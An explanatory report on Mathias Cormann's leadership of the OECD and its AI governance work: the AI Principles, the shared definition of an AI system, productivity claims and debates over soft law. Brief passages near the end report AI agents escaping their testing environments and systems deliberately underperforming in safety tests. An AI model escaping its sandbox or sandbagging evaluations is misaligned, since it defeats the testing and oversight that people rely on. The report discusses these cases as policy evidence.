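# Mathias Cormann and the OECD's role in international AI governance

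## Who Mathias Cormann is and what the OECD can do about AI

Mathias Cormann is a Belgian-born Australian politician who has led the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) since June 2021. The OECD is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation where 38 countries, most of them rich democracies, compare policies and agree on common standards in fields such as tax, trade and privacy. It began working on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2016, and in May 2019 its member governments adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, usually called the OECD AI Principles.

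Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, argues that countries and companies should govern AI through shared non-binding standards, common data and voluntary reporting. These standards are a form of soft law, meaning that states or companies agree to follow them but face no legal penalty if they don't. People disagree about whether such standards change governments' laws and policies, and whether companies' voluntary reports show how they manage AI's risks. Both questions depend partly on what kind of body the OECD is and how much of its work is Cormann's own.

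### From Australian finance minister to the OECD

Cormann comes from Eupen, in the German-speaking part of Belgium. He studied law, emigrated to Perth in 1996 and worked as a political adviser and then a health insurance manager. The Parliament of Australia records in *Former Senator the Hon Mathias Cormann* that he entered the Senate for Western Australia in June 2007, was finance minister from September 2013 to October 2020, and led the government in the Senate for most of his last three years in that job.

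As finance minister, Cormann set out to shrink Australia's government. In *Smaller, More Efficient and Effective Government*, Cormann (2014) announced that decisions made since the 2013 election would cut the number of government bodies by 251. The government had inherited 1,252 and wanted to get well below 1,000. He also announced a policy to limit the creation of new ones.

His case for open markets rests on a comparison he made as a student, when the Berlin Wall fell. In *Valedictory*, his farewell speech to the Senate, Cormann (2020) argued that West and East Germany started after the war with the same people, climate and geography. The West chose free enterprise, a social safety net and open trade, while the East chose socialism, and forty years later the gap in living standards was enormous. He concluded that a country that shelters an industry from foreign competition falls further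 behind, because innovation continues elsewhere. This argument was about trade and doesn't settle how a government should regulate a new technology, but it shows where his instincts lay before he took an international job.

The OECD's members took seven months to choose Cormann. He narrowly beat Cecilia Malmström, a former European trade commissioner, according to Agence Europe's *Australian Mathias Cormann elected Secretary General over Sweden’s Cecilia Malmström* (2021), and Greenpeace immediately attacked the choice over his record on fossil fuels and emissions trading. The members, then numbering 37, formally appointed him on 15 March 2021 (OECD, 2021). On 1 June he succeeded Ángel Gurría of Mexico, who had held the post for 15 years.

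In July 2025 the members renewed his mandate by consensus for what the OECD called a second and final five-year term, which began on 1 June 2026. In *OECD* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry welcomed the renewal and listed the global governance of AI among the organisation's priorities. Cormann's official biography, the OECD's *Secretary-General*, lists AI as one of five priorities, alongside growth, climate, trade and the spread of OECD standards. It mentions both the opportunities of AI and the need to manage its risks.

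### How the OECD reaches a decision

All formal acts of the OECD come from its Council, where every member country has a seat and the European Union also takes part. The *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), the OECD's founding treaty, gives each member one vote and requires the Council to act by mutual agreement, unless the members unanimously agree otherwise for a special case. A single government can therefore block a text by objecting, but if it abstains, the text passes and applies to the other members.

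The Council has two main instruments, Decisions and Recommendations. A Decision is legally binding on every member that did not abstain, once that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD describes it as a political commitment that Adherents are expected to "do their best to implement". An Adherent is a government, or the European Union, that has committed to a Recommendation, whether or not it is an OECD member. Governments chose a Recommendation for AI. They have used Decisions for rather specific arrangements. The OECD's *Decision of the Council* on the dumping of radioactive waste at sea, for example, set up a system of consultation and surveillance among participating countries.

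Even a Decision would bind governments, not companies, so it would affect an AI developer only once a government had turned it into national law.

Most of the work happens below the Council. More than 300 committees and working groups, made up largely of national officials, review policies and draft standards. The Secretariat, the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, supplies the research and the texts. The OECD says the Secretariat has more than 3,500 people.

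The AI Principles followed the usual route. In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form a group of outside experts. More than 50 joined, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their final paper into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text in March. Ministers adopted it in the Council on 22 May 2019. The process took about a year, which is quick for a text that three dozen governments all had to accept.

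The OECD also receives requests from outside its Council. The G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies, have no permanent staff, so their leaders often ask the OECD for analysis and drafting. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the new Recommendation. This brought the Recommendation's language to China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members. The G7 later put the OECD in charge of the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire for organisations that develop advanced AI. Such work gives the Secretariat some political weight but no new powers.

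IOD PARC's *Independent External Evaluation of the OECD* (2023), the first outside evaluation in the organisation's history, found that its main strengths included its non-binding standards and its peer reviews, in which governments examine one another's policies. IOD PARC is a British consultancy that worked for the OECD. The evaluation also found that members and staff were losing time to complex meetings and too many documents, and that the organisation needed to pay more attention to outcomes and less to its output of papers. It concentrated on economic surveillance, employment and climate change, so its praise for the standards and peer reviews is not a finding about AI. The criticism about outcomes is still relevant, because the OECD will struggle to show that its AI standards work if it tracks its publications more carefully than their effects.

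### What the Secretary-General can and cannot do

Cormann's formal powers are modest. Under the Convention, he chairs the Council when it meets at ambassador level and may submit proposals to it or to any other OECD body. A member country chairs the Council when ministers meet, as they did to adopt the AI Principles. Cormann appoints the staff within plans the Council approves, and presents the annual budget for its approval. He may not take instructions from any government, including Australia's.

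His office also gives him influence, because he can bring ministers and company executives together and draw public attention to a subject. OECD publications are published under his responsibility, although they commonly carry a notice that the views in them may not be those of the member countries. Governments have agreed to an OECD Recommendation on AI but not to a staff report, and a speech by Cormann commits only him.

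Cormann cannot legislate, because the Council adopts every OECD act. The Convention also gives him no power to enter a company's premises, demand its test results or fine it. Members promise to supply the OECD with the information it needs for its tasks, but that duty falls on governments. If an AI company declines to answer a question, he can ask again or ask a government to act.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives Cormann very little to do. In the current text, the Council "invites" him, as Secretary-General, and the Adherents to disseminate the Recommendation. It assigns the substantive work, such as writing practical guidance and reporting on how governments carry out the Principles, to the Digital Policy Committee and its working party on AI.

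### The 2019 AI Principles

The OECD Council adopted the Principles two years before Cormann joined the organisation, while he was still Australia's finance minister. Gurría presented them as "a global reference point for trustworthy AI" in a statement carried by AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD now counts 47 Adherents to the Principles.

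The text has two halves. The first contains five values and is meant for everyone with a stake in AI. It calls in particular on "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people with an active role in a system's life, from design to retirement. In the OECD's wording of 2019 the five are:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should bring benefits to people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the natural environment.
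- **Human-centred values and fairness.** AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards such as room for human decision.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks at every phase.
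- **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four values.

The second half is for governments and has five policy recommendations:

- **Investing in AI research and development**, including research on its social, legal and ethical implications, and in open datasets.
- **Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI**, meaning the infrastructure, the technologies and safe ways of sharing data.
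- **Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI**, with controlled settings for trying out new systems and a review of existing rules so that they encourage innovation and competition.
- **Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation**, through training and support for workers whom AI displaces.
- **International co-operation for trustworthy AI**, including common technical standards and indicators that allow comparison between countries.

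Most of this is hard to disagree with, partly by design. The drafters wanted a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field. They tied several of the duties on AI actors to what is "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art", and they set no penalties or numerical thresholds. A government can therefore adhere to the Principles whether it passes a strict AI law or none at all. Three of the five policy items are mainly about getting more AI built and used, and most of the protective content is among the values.

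The Recommendation is more exact in its definitions. The 2019 text counted a machine-based system as AI if it could work towards objectives that people had defined by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions, and if these affected a real or virtual environment. Different countries' rules need a shared definition to work together, which is known as interoperability, since two laws can hardly fit together if they cover different things. The members revised the definition in 2023 and the Principles in 2024, during Cormann's tenure.

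### The range of the OECD's AI work

The OECD has built a fairly large programme around the Principles, some of it before Cormann's tenure. The OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website with a live database of national AI strategies and policies, opened in February 2020 together with an informal network of outside experts. It later added a catalogue of tools and metrics for making AI systems more trustworthy. In 2022 the member governments created a working party on AI governance, and the OECD published a framework for classifying AI systems, which helps policymakers distinguish, say, a film recommender from a system that helps diagnose cancer. The framework describes a system along five dimensions: people and planet (whom it affects), economic context (the sector and setting in which it operates), data and input, the AI model, and task and output. The Global Forum on Technology, which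 started work in 2023, brings together governments, companies and researchers to discuss emerging technologies more broadly, including quantum computing and synthetic biology. The Global Partnership on AI, a separate group of governments, merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. Secretariat studies have covered the computing power that countries need for AI and its environmental footprint, privacy, competition between AI firms, intellectual property in training data, and governments' own use of AI. These studies offer research and advice, but unlike the Recommendation, they carry no commitment from governments to act.

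## What Cormann says about AI's benefits and risks

Cormann's case for AI is mainly economic. He argues that AI will raise living standards if enough firms and workers adopt it, and that they will adopt it only if they trust it. He therefore thinks governments should promote AI and manage its risks at the same time. He made this argument most fully in a keynote on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international AI summits. The OECD (2026) had announced a speech on "harnessing the opportunities of Artificial Intelligence". The only public text seems to be the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), in which some words are garbled.

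### Productivity and trust

In the keynote, Cormann said that strong adoption of AI could raise labour productivity by up to one percentage point a year across OECD and G20 countries over the next decade. Labour productivity is the value people produce per hour of work. The gains would compound over time. If productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year, a worker who produces €100 an hour today would produce about €110 after ten years. With growth of 2% a year, the same worker would produce about €122, or roughly 10% more.

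In *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Évian summit, Cormann wrote that AI could add 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in the G7 countries, depending on how quickly they adopt it. Over ten years, that would raise output per hour by about 2% to 14%.

The range matches the work of OECD economists Francesco Filippucci and colleagues in *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (2025). They started from studies of how much AI helps people with particular tasks, estimated how much of each industry's work AI could affect, and made several assumptions about how fast firms would adopt it. They then used a model of the whole economy to add up the effects. Because they assumed the rates of adoption, their results show how much adoption matters but not which policies would speed it up.

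The OECD believes the overall size of the gain from AI remains hard to predict, according to Karamanli (2026) in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The OECD expects efficiency gains in fields such as finance, media and professional services, and less effect in farming, construction and elder care, where much of the work is physical.

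Cormann concludes that governments should adopt "pro-innovation, pro-adoption, and pro-safety" policies. He doesn't think markets will do everything by themselves. In the keynote, he pointed out that public policy had shaped the technologies AI depends on, from internet connections to semiconductors.

Cormann connects the "pro-adoption" part to the "pro-safety" part through trust. At a panel on AI safety the same day, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he argued that without public trust "even the most powerful AI tools will struggle to gain broad adoption". This is plausible, but recent experience doesn't support it very clearly. The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, even though media reports of AI incidents and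 hazards (events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could have) more than tripled between 2022 and 2025 by Cormann's own count. Cormann could fairly reply that about four firms in five had still not adopted AI, and that distrust may be holding some of them back.

### Jobs, training and investment

Cormann told the New Delhi summit that AI might displace some workers. He said about 27% of employment is in the occupations at highest risk of automation when the OECD takes AI into account. The OECD published this figure in its 2023 *Employment Outlook*, where an occupation counted as high-risk if it relied on more than 25 of about 100 skills and abilities that AI experts considered easy to automate. The figure measures what machines could do in a job and doesn't forecast that 27% of workers will lose theirs. It also predates today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision,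 so the experts might well give different answers now.

His main remedy is training, but he worries about unequal access to it. He said that only 23% of adults with low literacy skills take part in relevant AI training, against 61% of those with higher skills. These percentages look too high for AI training alone and probably describe adult training more broadly, since only about a third of people in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025. Even so, a gap that large would leave out many of the people who most need help. Cormann wants more flexible courses, split into smaller units and suited to people's circumstances and work experience. The OECD and the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, also prepared a collection of example policies for the summit.

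By September 2026, Cormann was emphasizing reassurance more. In Euronews' *Europe cannot afford to miss AI transformation, with fiscal dividend within reach* (2026), he argued that AI could raise productivity, wages and living standards, but only if Europe moved quickly to support adoption. According to RIA Novosti's *Генсек ОЭСР рассказал об эффектах от внедрения ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the article, he wrote that OECD research had so far found no evidence that AI reduces total employment, and that vacancies had grown in the sectors that use AI most. He thought new technology explained only a limited part of young people's difficulty finding work. He also presented productivity as an answer to Europe's shrinking working-age population.

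This is consistent with the 27% figure, which concerns what AI could do, while the September article concerned what had happened so far. Karamanli likewise reports that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. But particular groups can lose out even if total employment doesn't fall, and she warns that young people are vulnerable because entry-level jobs are easier to automate. The evidence also comes from a period when a fifth of firms used AI, so it is a poor guide to what happens when most firms use it, as Cormann recommends.

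In New Delhi, Cormann said that AI firms now attract 61% of the world's venture capital (money invested in young companies), up from 30% three years earlier. That share comes to $259 billion, and US firms account for three-quarters of it, or about $194 billion. Large technology companies plan to spend almost $750 billion more on AI infrastructure in 2026. This spending reflects investors' hopes for productivity gains and isn't evidence that the gains have arrived.

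In Bloomberg's *AI investment to keep rising and boost world economy, OECD says* (2025), Cormann predicted that AI investment would keep increasing "for some time" and that productivity would benefit in the medium to long term. The downside risks he named were tariffs, uncertainty over trade and other structural pressures. The OECD's *Economic Outlook* of that month also warned that optimism about AI profits had pushed up share prices, which could fall abruptly if the profits disappointed. Such a fall would hurt investors and slow growth, and it could happen even if the technology worked well, because AI could still earn less than investors had paid for it.

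### From Bletchley to New Delhi

There is little public record of Cormann at the first three summits. The United Kingdom held the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems), according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). No statement by Cormann from that summit appears to be on record. None appears to be on record from the Seoul summit in May 2024 either, although the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada lists the head of the OECD among the participants and the Prime Minister of Canada confirms that the organisation attended the leaders' session.

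The OECD listed Cormann among the leaders gathering for the Paris summit in February 2025, the same week it launched the Hiroshima reporting framework. The OECD (2025) also named him as a speaker, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others, at a conference a few days earlier that was closer to the subject of severe risk. This was the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a scientific and professional society. No text of any remarks he made at either event seems to be public.

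The best evidence of Cormann's views from this period is his speech at the Global Partnership on AI's December 2024 meeting in Belgrade. He said the OECD was providing analysis for the British, Korean and French AI summits (OECD, 2024), so the organisation contributed even to those for which there are no remarks from him.

The summits changed over these years in ways that suited Cormann's approach. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, argues that discussion in Seoul extended beyond the leading laboratories to the use of AI across the economy, and that "action" replaced "safety" in the title of the Paris summit, where governments presented spending plans. The OECD described the New Delhi summit as a shift towards delivery, results and the effects of AI on people's lives.

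### The risks Cormann names

Cormann gave his longest list of risks in Belgrade: ethical concerns, disruption to jobs, security threats, loss of privacy, weak competition that could widen inequality, and the energy that large models consume. He wanted governments to coordinate their responses well, ideally worldwide. On "strengthening AI safety", he talked about digital security, saying that AI can help defenders detect attacks but can also make attacks worse. He proposed a common format for reporting incidents and hazards.

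Cormann's New Delhi keynote was narrower. Besides displacement, he mentioned that AI agents needed better security, privacy and accuracy "to support further adoption". Four months later, opening the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, Cormann (2026) described an intensifying race for leadership in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. He listed AI governance as a priority for his second term but did not discuss AI's dangers.

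Cormann went further on the New Delhi safety panel than in any of his prepared speeches. He said that markets reward companies for speed, while AI develops faster than governments usually make policy. "Occasionally we should slow down," he said, and sometimes developers should pause to test, monitor and audit their systems and share what they learn. The quotation comes from an automatic transcript, but the Manila Times' *"GenAI risks overtake safety systems," says tech experts* (2026) also reported the remark.

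Cormann proposed occasional pauses to build confidence in particular AI systems, but he did not say who would order one or what evidence would trigger it. Another panellist, Jaan Tallinn, an AI investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wanted far stricter limits. The institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people, until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe.

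When asked which piece of safety infrastructure mattered most for frontier AI, Cormann chose coordinated transparency and incident reporting. He wants companies and governments to share information about failures and near misses, and he suggested that this could grow into an international response centre that would pass alerts between governments and laboratories. Companies would not face legal or commercial penalties for reporting in good faith. At the end of the panel, he warned against looking for a single fix and said that governments had to catch up "right across the board".

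Cormann did not discuss catastrophic harm from AI in any of these speeches and remarks, or mention loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. He appears to have made no public statement on either subject, even though Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had opened the New Delhi panel by naming "loss of human control altogether" as a harm that would cross borders.

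### What the OECD's experts add

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which Russell co-chaired, has been more direct. It advised on a 2024 report, *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*. The report drew on research and the group's judgements to narrow long lists of possibilities to ten priority benefits, ten risks and ten policy actions.

Several of the risks, including cyberattacks, privacy violations and inequality, are also on Cormann's Belgrade list. His list does not include the experts' worries that developers might race to release systems without investing enough in safety, that they might lack adequate methods for making a system's goals match what people want, and that failures in critical systems could cause disasters. The policy priorities included clearer rules on liability, "red lines" that AI must not cross, and more investment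 in safety research. Unlike an occasional pause, red lines would rule out some uses or behaviour in advance.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, introduced in June 2025, compare AI with human abilities in nine areas, including language, problem solving, creativity and the handling of objects. Each area has five levels, and the fifth roughly matches human performance. The first ratings put AI at level two or three in every area, but they are a poor guide to present risk because they described systems from late 2024, which today's models have far surpassed. The scale also doesn't measure danger, since a system with a middling score for general problem solving could still be very good at breaking into computers.

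The OECD is listed as a backer of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, but its role is small. It nominated a representative to the panel that advises the writers. The report's conclusions are therefore not OECD policy or Cormann's opinion, but he has had access to a detailed account of severe risks through the OECD.

By the end of 2026, some of these concerns had become less hypothetical. On 4 December, the OECD published on its AI website the article on uncertainty that also gives the adoption figures. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, who wrote it in their own names and not on the OECD's behalf, report that agents from several leading AI companies had recently escaped their testing environments. Officials normally judge a risk by estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé argue that nobody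 can estimate these reliably for many new AI risks, because there is little history to go on, models change quickly, and tests don't always predict how a system will behave in use.

They recommend that governments reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the ability to change course. Cormann wants to base trust on "objective evidence", but a government that waits for conclusive evidence may get it only after the harm has happened.

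### The dispute over leading with adoption

Critics of an adoption-first approach can argue that a country that adopts AI slowly gives up some income each year but can still adopt it later, whereas it may not be able to recover from a catastrophe. Averages such as one point of productivity a year don't measure a small chance of disaster, so a policy that looks cautious on those numbers may not be.

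Public trust is also an unreliable guide to safety. The Manila Times reported that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the New Delhi gathering about laboratory evidence of systems deliberately underperforming in safety tests. A company could therefore test a dangerous system, publish reassuring results and win the public's trust. By Cormann's argument, developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as inaccurate answers or leaked data, but much less reason to look for faults that stay hidden until a system is in wide use.

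Competition makes Cormann's call for pauses harder to put into practice. Tallinn told the panel that the heads of two leading AI companies had called for a slowdown a month earlier but couldn't slow down alone. Cormann himself had observed that markets reward speed. If he is right, companies will pause voluntarily only when their rivals do too, and he did not explain how to bring that about.

The reply is that the OECD should focus on economics, because it has economists and employment data, while other bodies specialise in testing dangerous capabilities. Delay would also harm people, since 10% more output per hour would help pay for pensions, schools and health care in ageing countries. Business at OECD's *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* calls on member governments to support market-driven innovation and to help businesses of all sizes adopt AI responsibly. That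 advice may be good even though companies have an obvious interest in it.

Cormann also has a diplomatic reason not to campaign on loss of control, since he could lose the co-operation of governments that now accept shared definitions and incident reporting. The OECD normally acts by consensus, and its members disagree about AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement at the Paris summit, which CEPA attributes partly to a fear that it would slow innovation.

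This reply is fairly convincing about how the OECD should divide its work. It's weaker as a defence of Cormann's silence on the worst outcomes, because he has chosen to give advice on frontier safety as well as on growth. He could acknowledge those outcomes and still argue for adoption, as the 2024 report did when it listed benefits and severe risks together. Acknowledging them would also affect which measures he recommends, because incident reporting works best for failures that are frequent and small enough to learn from, whereas an irreversible failure calls for limits that governments set beforehand.

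## Whether non-binding OECD standards shape law and policy

Cormann thinks countries' AI rules can differ and still work together if they share definitions and principles. When ministers revised the OECD AI Principles in May 2024, he said the new text would provide "a blueprint for global interoperability on AI policy" (OECD, 2024). Suppose a company sells the same diagnostic software in Canada, Japan and France. If all three countries define an AI system and the stages of its life cycle the same way, the company can reuse much of its documentation, even if each regulator wants different safeguards.

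OECD staff argue in a blog post, *Evolving with innovation*, that keeping the Principles non-binding lets governments fit them to their own laws and resources at a manageable pace and still end up with rules that are "different but not conflicting". Business at OECD, which represents companies at the organisation, also wants interoperable rules, because fragmented ones raise the cost of trade. But it suggests going beyond a shared vocabulary to mutual recognition agreements, under which one country accepts another's checks on a product. Governments would sign these only if they trusted each other's requirements, and a common definition can't create that trust.

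### What the critics object to

Critics reply that governments and companies face no penalty for ignoring the Principles. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, calls in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* for an international AI treaty, bans on AI systems that undermine human rights, and enforcement of existing frameworks. The European Trade Union Confederation made a similar demand in 2022, calling for a binding EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. The OECD Recommendation mentions labour rights and talks between employers, unions and governments, but a worker can't sue an employer for breaching it.

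Some scholars object to the broad wording. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political disagreement. Two governments can both endorse fairness, for instance, while one bans facial recognition in public places and the other installs it widely. Medicine has broad principles too, but doctors have duties to their patients, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and regulators who can punish them. Mittelstadt thought AI development lacked most of these.

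Another objection is that rich countries write the standards. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives, including the OECD AI Principles, and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the Principles, but the OECD's members adopt and revise them. By December 2023 Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine had adhered. China and India had not, and Egypt was the only African Adherent.

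Some Adherents share the critics' doubts. The OECD (2024) reported to ministers on a questionnaire it had sent to national officials. Most reported that adhering had helped them. Some found it hard to turn the values into practical measures, and several thought the Principles could not control AI's risks without regulation. One wanted more work on whether the Principles are effective for frontier systems.

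These objections are right about what a Recommendation can do by itself. Cormann's case is mainly about what happens when legislators later put OECD wording into laws that carry penalties. The definition of an AI system is the best place to look for this, because readers can compare the OECD text with the laws word by word.

### The definition of an AI system

The OECD Council revised its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, while the EU was finishing its AI Act. The Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, defines the term in almost the same words.

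| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Operation | Makes outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Same as OECD, 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | Same as OECD, 2023 |
| Environment | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
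| Autonomy | Designed to operate with varying levels | Differs between systems | Designed to operate with varying levels |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Differs between systems | A system "may exhibit" it |

OECD staff explained the changes in a post on the OECD's AI website. They replaced "human-defined" objectives because a system can have goals that nobody programmed directly. A large language model, for example, acquires some objectives by imitating human text and others from people's ratings of its answers. The new phrase about inference describes how a system turns an input into an output. An image recogniser does this when it passes a picture's pixels through a neural network to produce a label.

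The word "content" made clear that the definition covers generative AI, although staff considered text and images technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. "Physical" replaced "real" because virtual environments are real too. The term "adaptiveness" covers systems that keep changing in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its owner.

The OECD and EU definitions differ mainly in how they treat autonomy. The OECD dropped "designed to operate with varying levels" because readers might wrongly take it to mean that a single system's autonomy could change over time. The EU kept the phrase in Article 3 of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat some independence from human control as a necessary condition and adaptiveness as optional.

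A benefits office might use a program that approves a claim whenever the applicant earns less than €15,000 and has at least two children, with both rules written by officials. The program takes an input and produces a decision, and OECD staff count rules among the inputs a system can use, so the OECD's definition alone leaves room for argument about whether the program is AI. It probably isn't AI under EU law, because Recital 12 of the AI Act, which helps courts and regulators interpret the Act, excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission's guidelines also exclude ordinary spreadsheets and database searches.

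Now suppose the office trains a model on thousands of past claims to predict which new ones are fraudulent. The model learns a rule from the data, instead of applying one written by an official, and uses it to score each new claim. This is an AI system under both definitions, and the Commission gives a trained fraud detector as an example.

The boundary is less clear than these two cases suggest. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though doctors supplied the knowledge by hand. It excludes a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula. It also excludes some software that learns from data but performs no better than a basic statistical rule, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A regulator elsewhere could adopt the OECD's wording and decide all of these cases differently.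 Even in the EU, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision.

### What the shared definition proves

The EU's use of the definition is good evidence that an OECD standard has shaped binding law. Under Recital 12, the Act's definition is meant to align closely with international organisations' work on AI, and the two definitions match too closely for this to be a coincidence.

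But influence ran in both directions. OECD staff wrote that the update was well timed to align the definition with rules being prepared in the EU and Japan. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act listed "content" among an AI system's outputs two years before the OECD added the word. The OECD gave governments a useful place to agree on common wording, but it did not come up with all of that wording itself.

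The definition has spread beyond the EU. According to the OECD, the Council of Europe used it in its convention on AI, a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. CAIDP wants governments to support a treaty of this kind. Critics consider the OECD's non-binding standards too weak and prefer binding law, but in this case one of those standards supplied part of a binding treaty.

None of this gives countries the same obligations. The EU Act bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and requires transparency for a few others. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. These categories come from EU legislation and do not follow from the definition. For example, an AI tool for ranking job applicants is high-risk under the Act, so its provider must manage its risks and allow for human oversight. Another country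 could copy the definition exactly and regulate the same tool only through its ordinary employment law.

A company selling in both places would know that its product counts as AI in each and could reuse some of its documentation, but it would still have to meet two sets of requirements. Cormann is therefore right that common definitions make it easier to make laws compatible, though most of that work remains after governments agree on the definitions.

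### The 2024 revision of the Principles

On 3 May 2024, ministers from the member countries, meeting as the OECD Council, revised the Principles, mainly in response to generative AI. The OECD's digital policy committee had proposed the changes. At the time of the revision, the Principles had 47 Adherents: the 38 members, the eight other countries and the European Union. Cormann said the Principles were a global reference point and would help policymakers keep pace with the technology.

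Under the main addition on safety, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This was a sensible addition, and it has become more relevant as AI agents do longer tasks by themselves. But the text calls for such mechanisms only "as appropriate", leaves open who should decide to use them, and creates no clear duty for developers to shut a system down. CAIDP recommends a "termination obligation", which would create that duty in some circumstances.

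The revision also covers information integrity, meaning the reliability of information. Under it, AI actors should address false and misleading information that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. Mechanisms to protect information integrity should be in place "where technically feasible". The 2019 safety principle already covered foreseeable misuse. Under the revision, AI actors should also have safeguards, such as human oversight, against intentional and unintentional misuse and against uses outside a system's intended purpose.

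Ministers moved risk management and the tracing of data and decisions from the safety principle to the accountability principle. They added responsible business conduct, which includes working with suppliers and users to deal with risks, and named labour and intellectual property rights among the things at risk. They also added an explicit mention of "environmental sustainability", but set no target for energy or water use.

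The change on transparency is more mixed. AI actors should now explain a system's capabilities and limitations, and where its data came from. In the 2019 text, people harmed by a system could challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. In the OECD's current text, the plain explanation is meant to help people understand an output, and developers should provide it only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge an output should still get information, but the text no longer says it must be plain, so the new version, though longer, is arguably a little weaker on this point.

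These qualifications are probably the price of getting so many governments to agree, but they also support the critics' complaint about breadth.

### Evidence of wider effects

The OECD's 2024 report found that 41 Adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported drawing on the Principles in their strategies. Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for the public sector, and the United Kingdom's proposed approach to AI regulation followed them closely. This is fairly good evidence that officials read the Principles and find them useful, but weaker evidence that the Principles changed what governments did, because many would have written an AI strategy anyway.

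The report also counted 1,020 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, of which Adherents had reported 850. National officials supply the database's entries, so the total depends on what they choose to submit. A study from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, found that the database listed some programmes twice, including Australian PhD scholarships in AI.

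A close match between national rules and the Principles can reflect how researchers sort the rules, as well as what governments copied. Giardini and Fritz had matched 74 types of regulatory requirement to the Principles' five values. After the OECD moved risk management to accountability, they redid the matching, and the share of requirements under accountability rose to 32%, although no law had changed (*The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, 2024).

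In February 2026 the OECD introduced a more systematic measure, the OECD.AI Index, which it presents as a way to assess national AI capabilities and track progress in implementing the Recommendation (OECD, 2026). These can differ, since a country may have excellent laboratories and poor safeguards. The Index has five components, one for each of the Recommendation's policy areas: research and development, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. It has no separate component for values such as fairness, transparency and safety.

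According to the OECD's technical paper, staff built the Index from 28 indicators. They estimated missing values, put the indicators on a common scale, weighted them and combined them. The resulting country profiles show relative strengths and areas for improvement. The OECD does not intend them as a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation. It also warns against reading too much into year-to-year changes, because the indicators and data may change too. The Index therefore provides no overall finding about how far governments have carried out the Recommendation.

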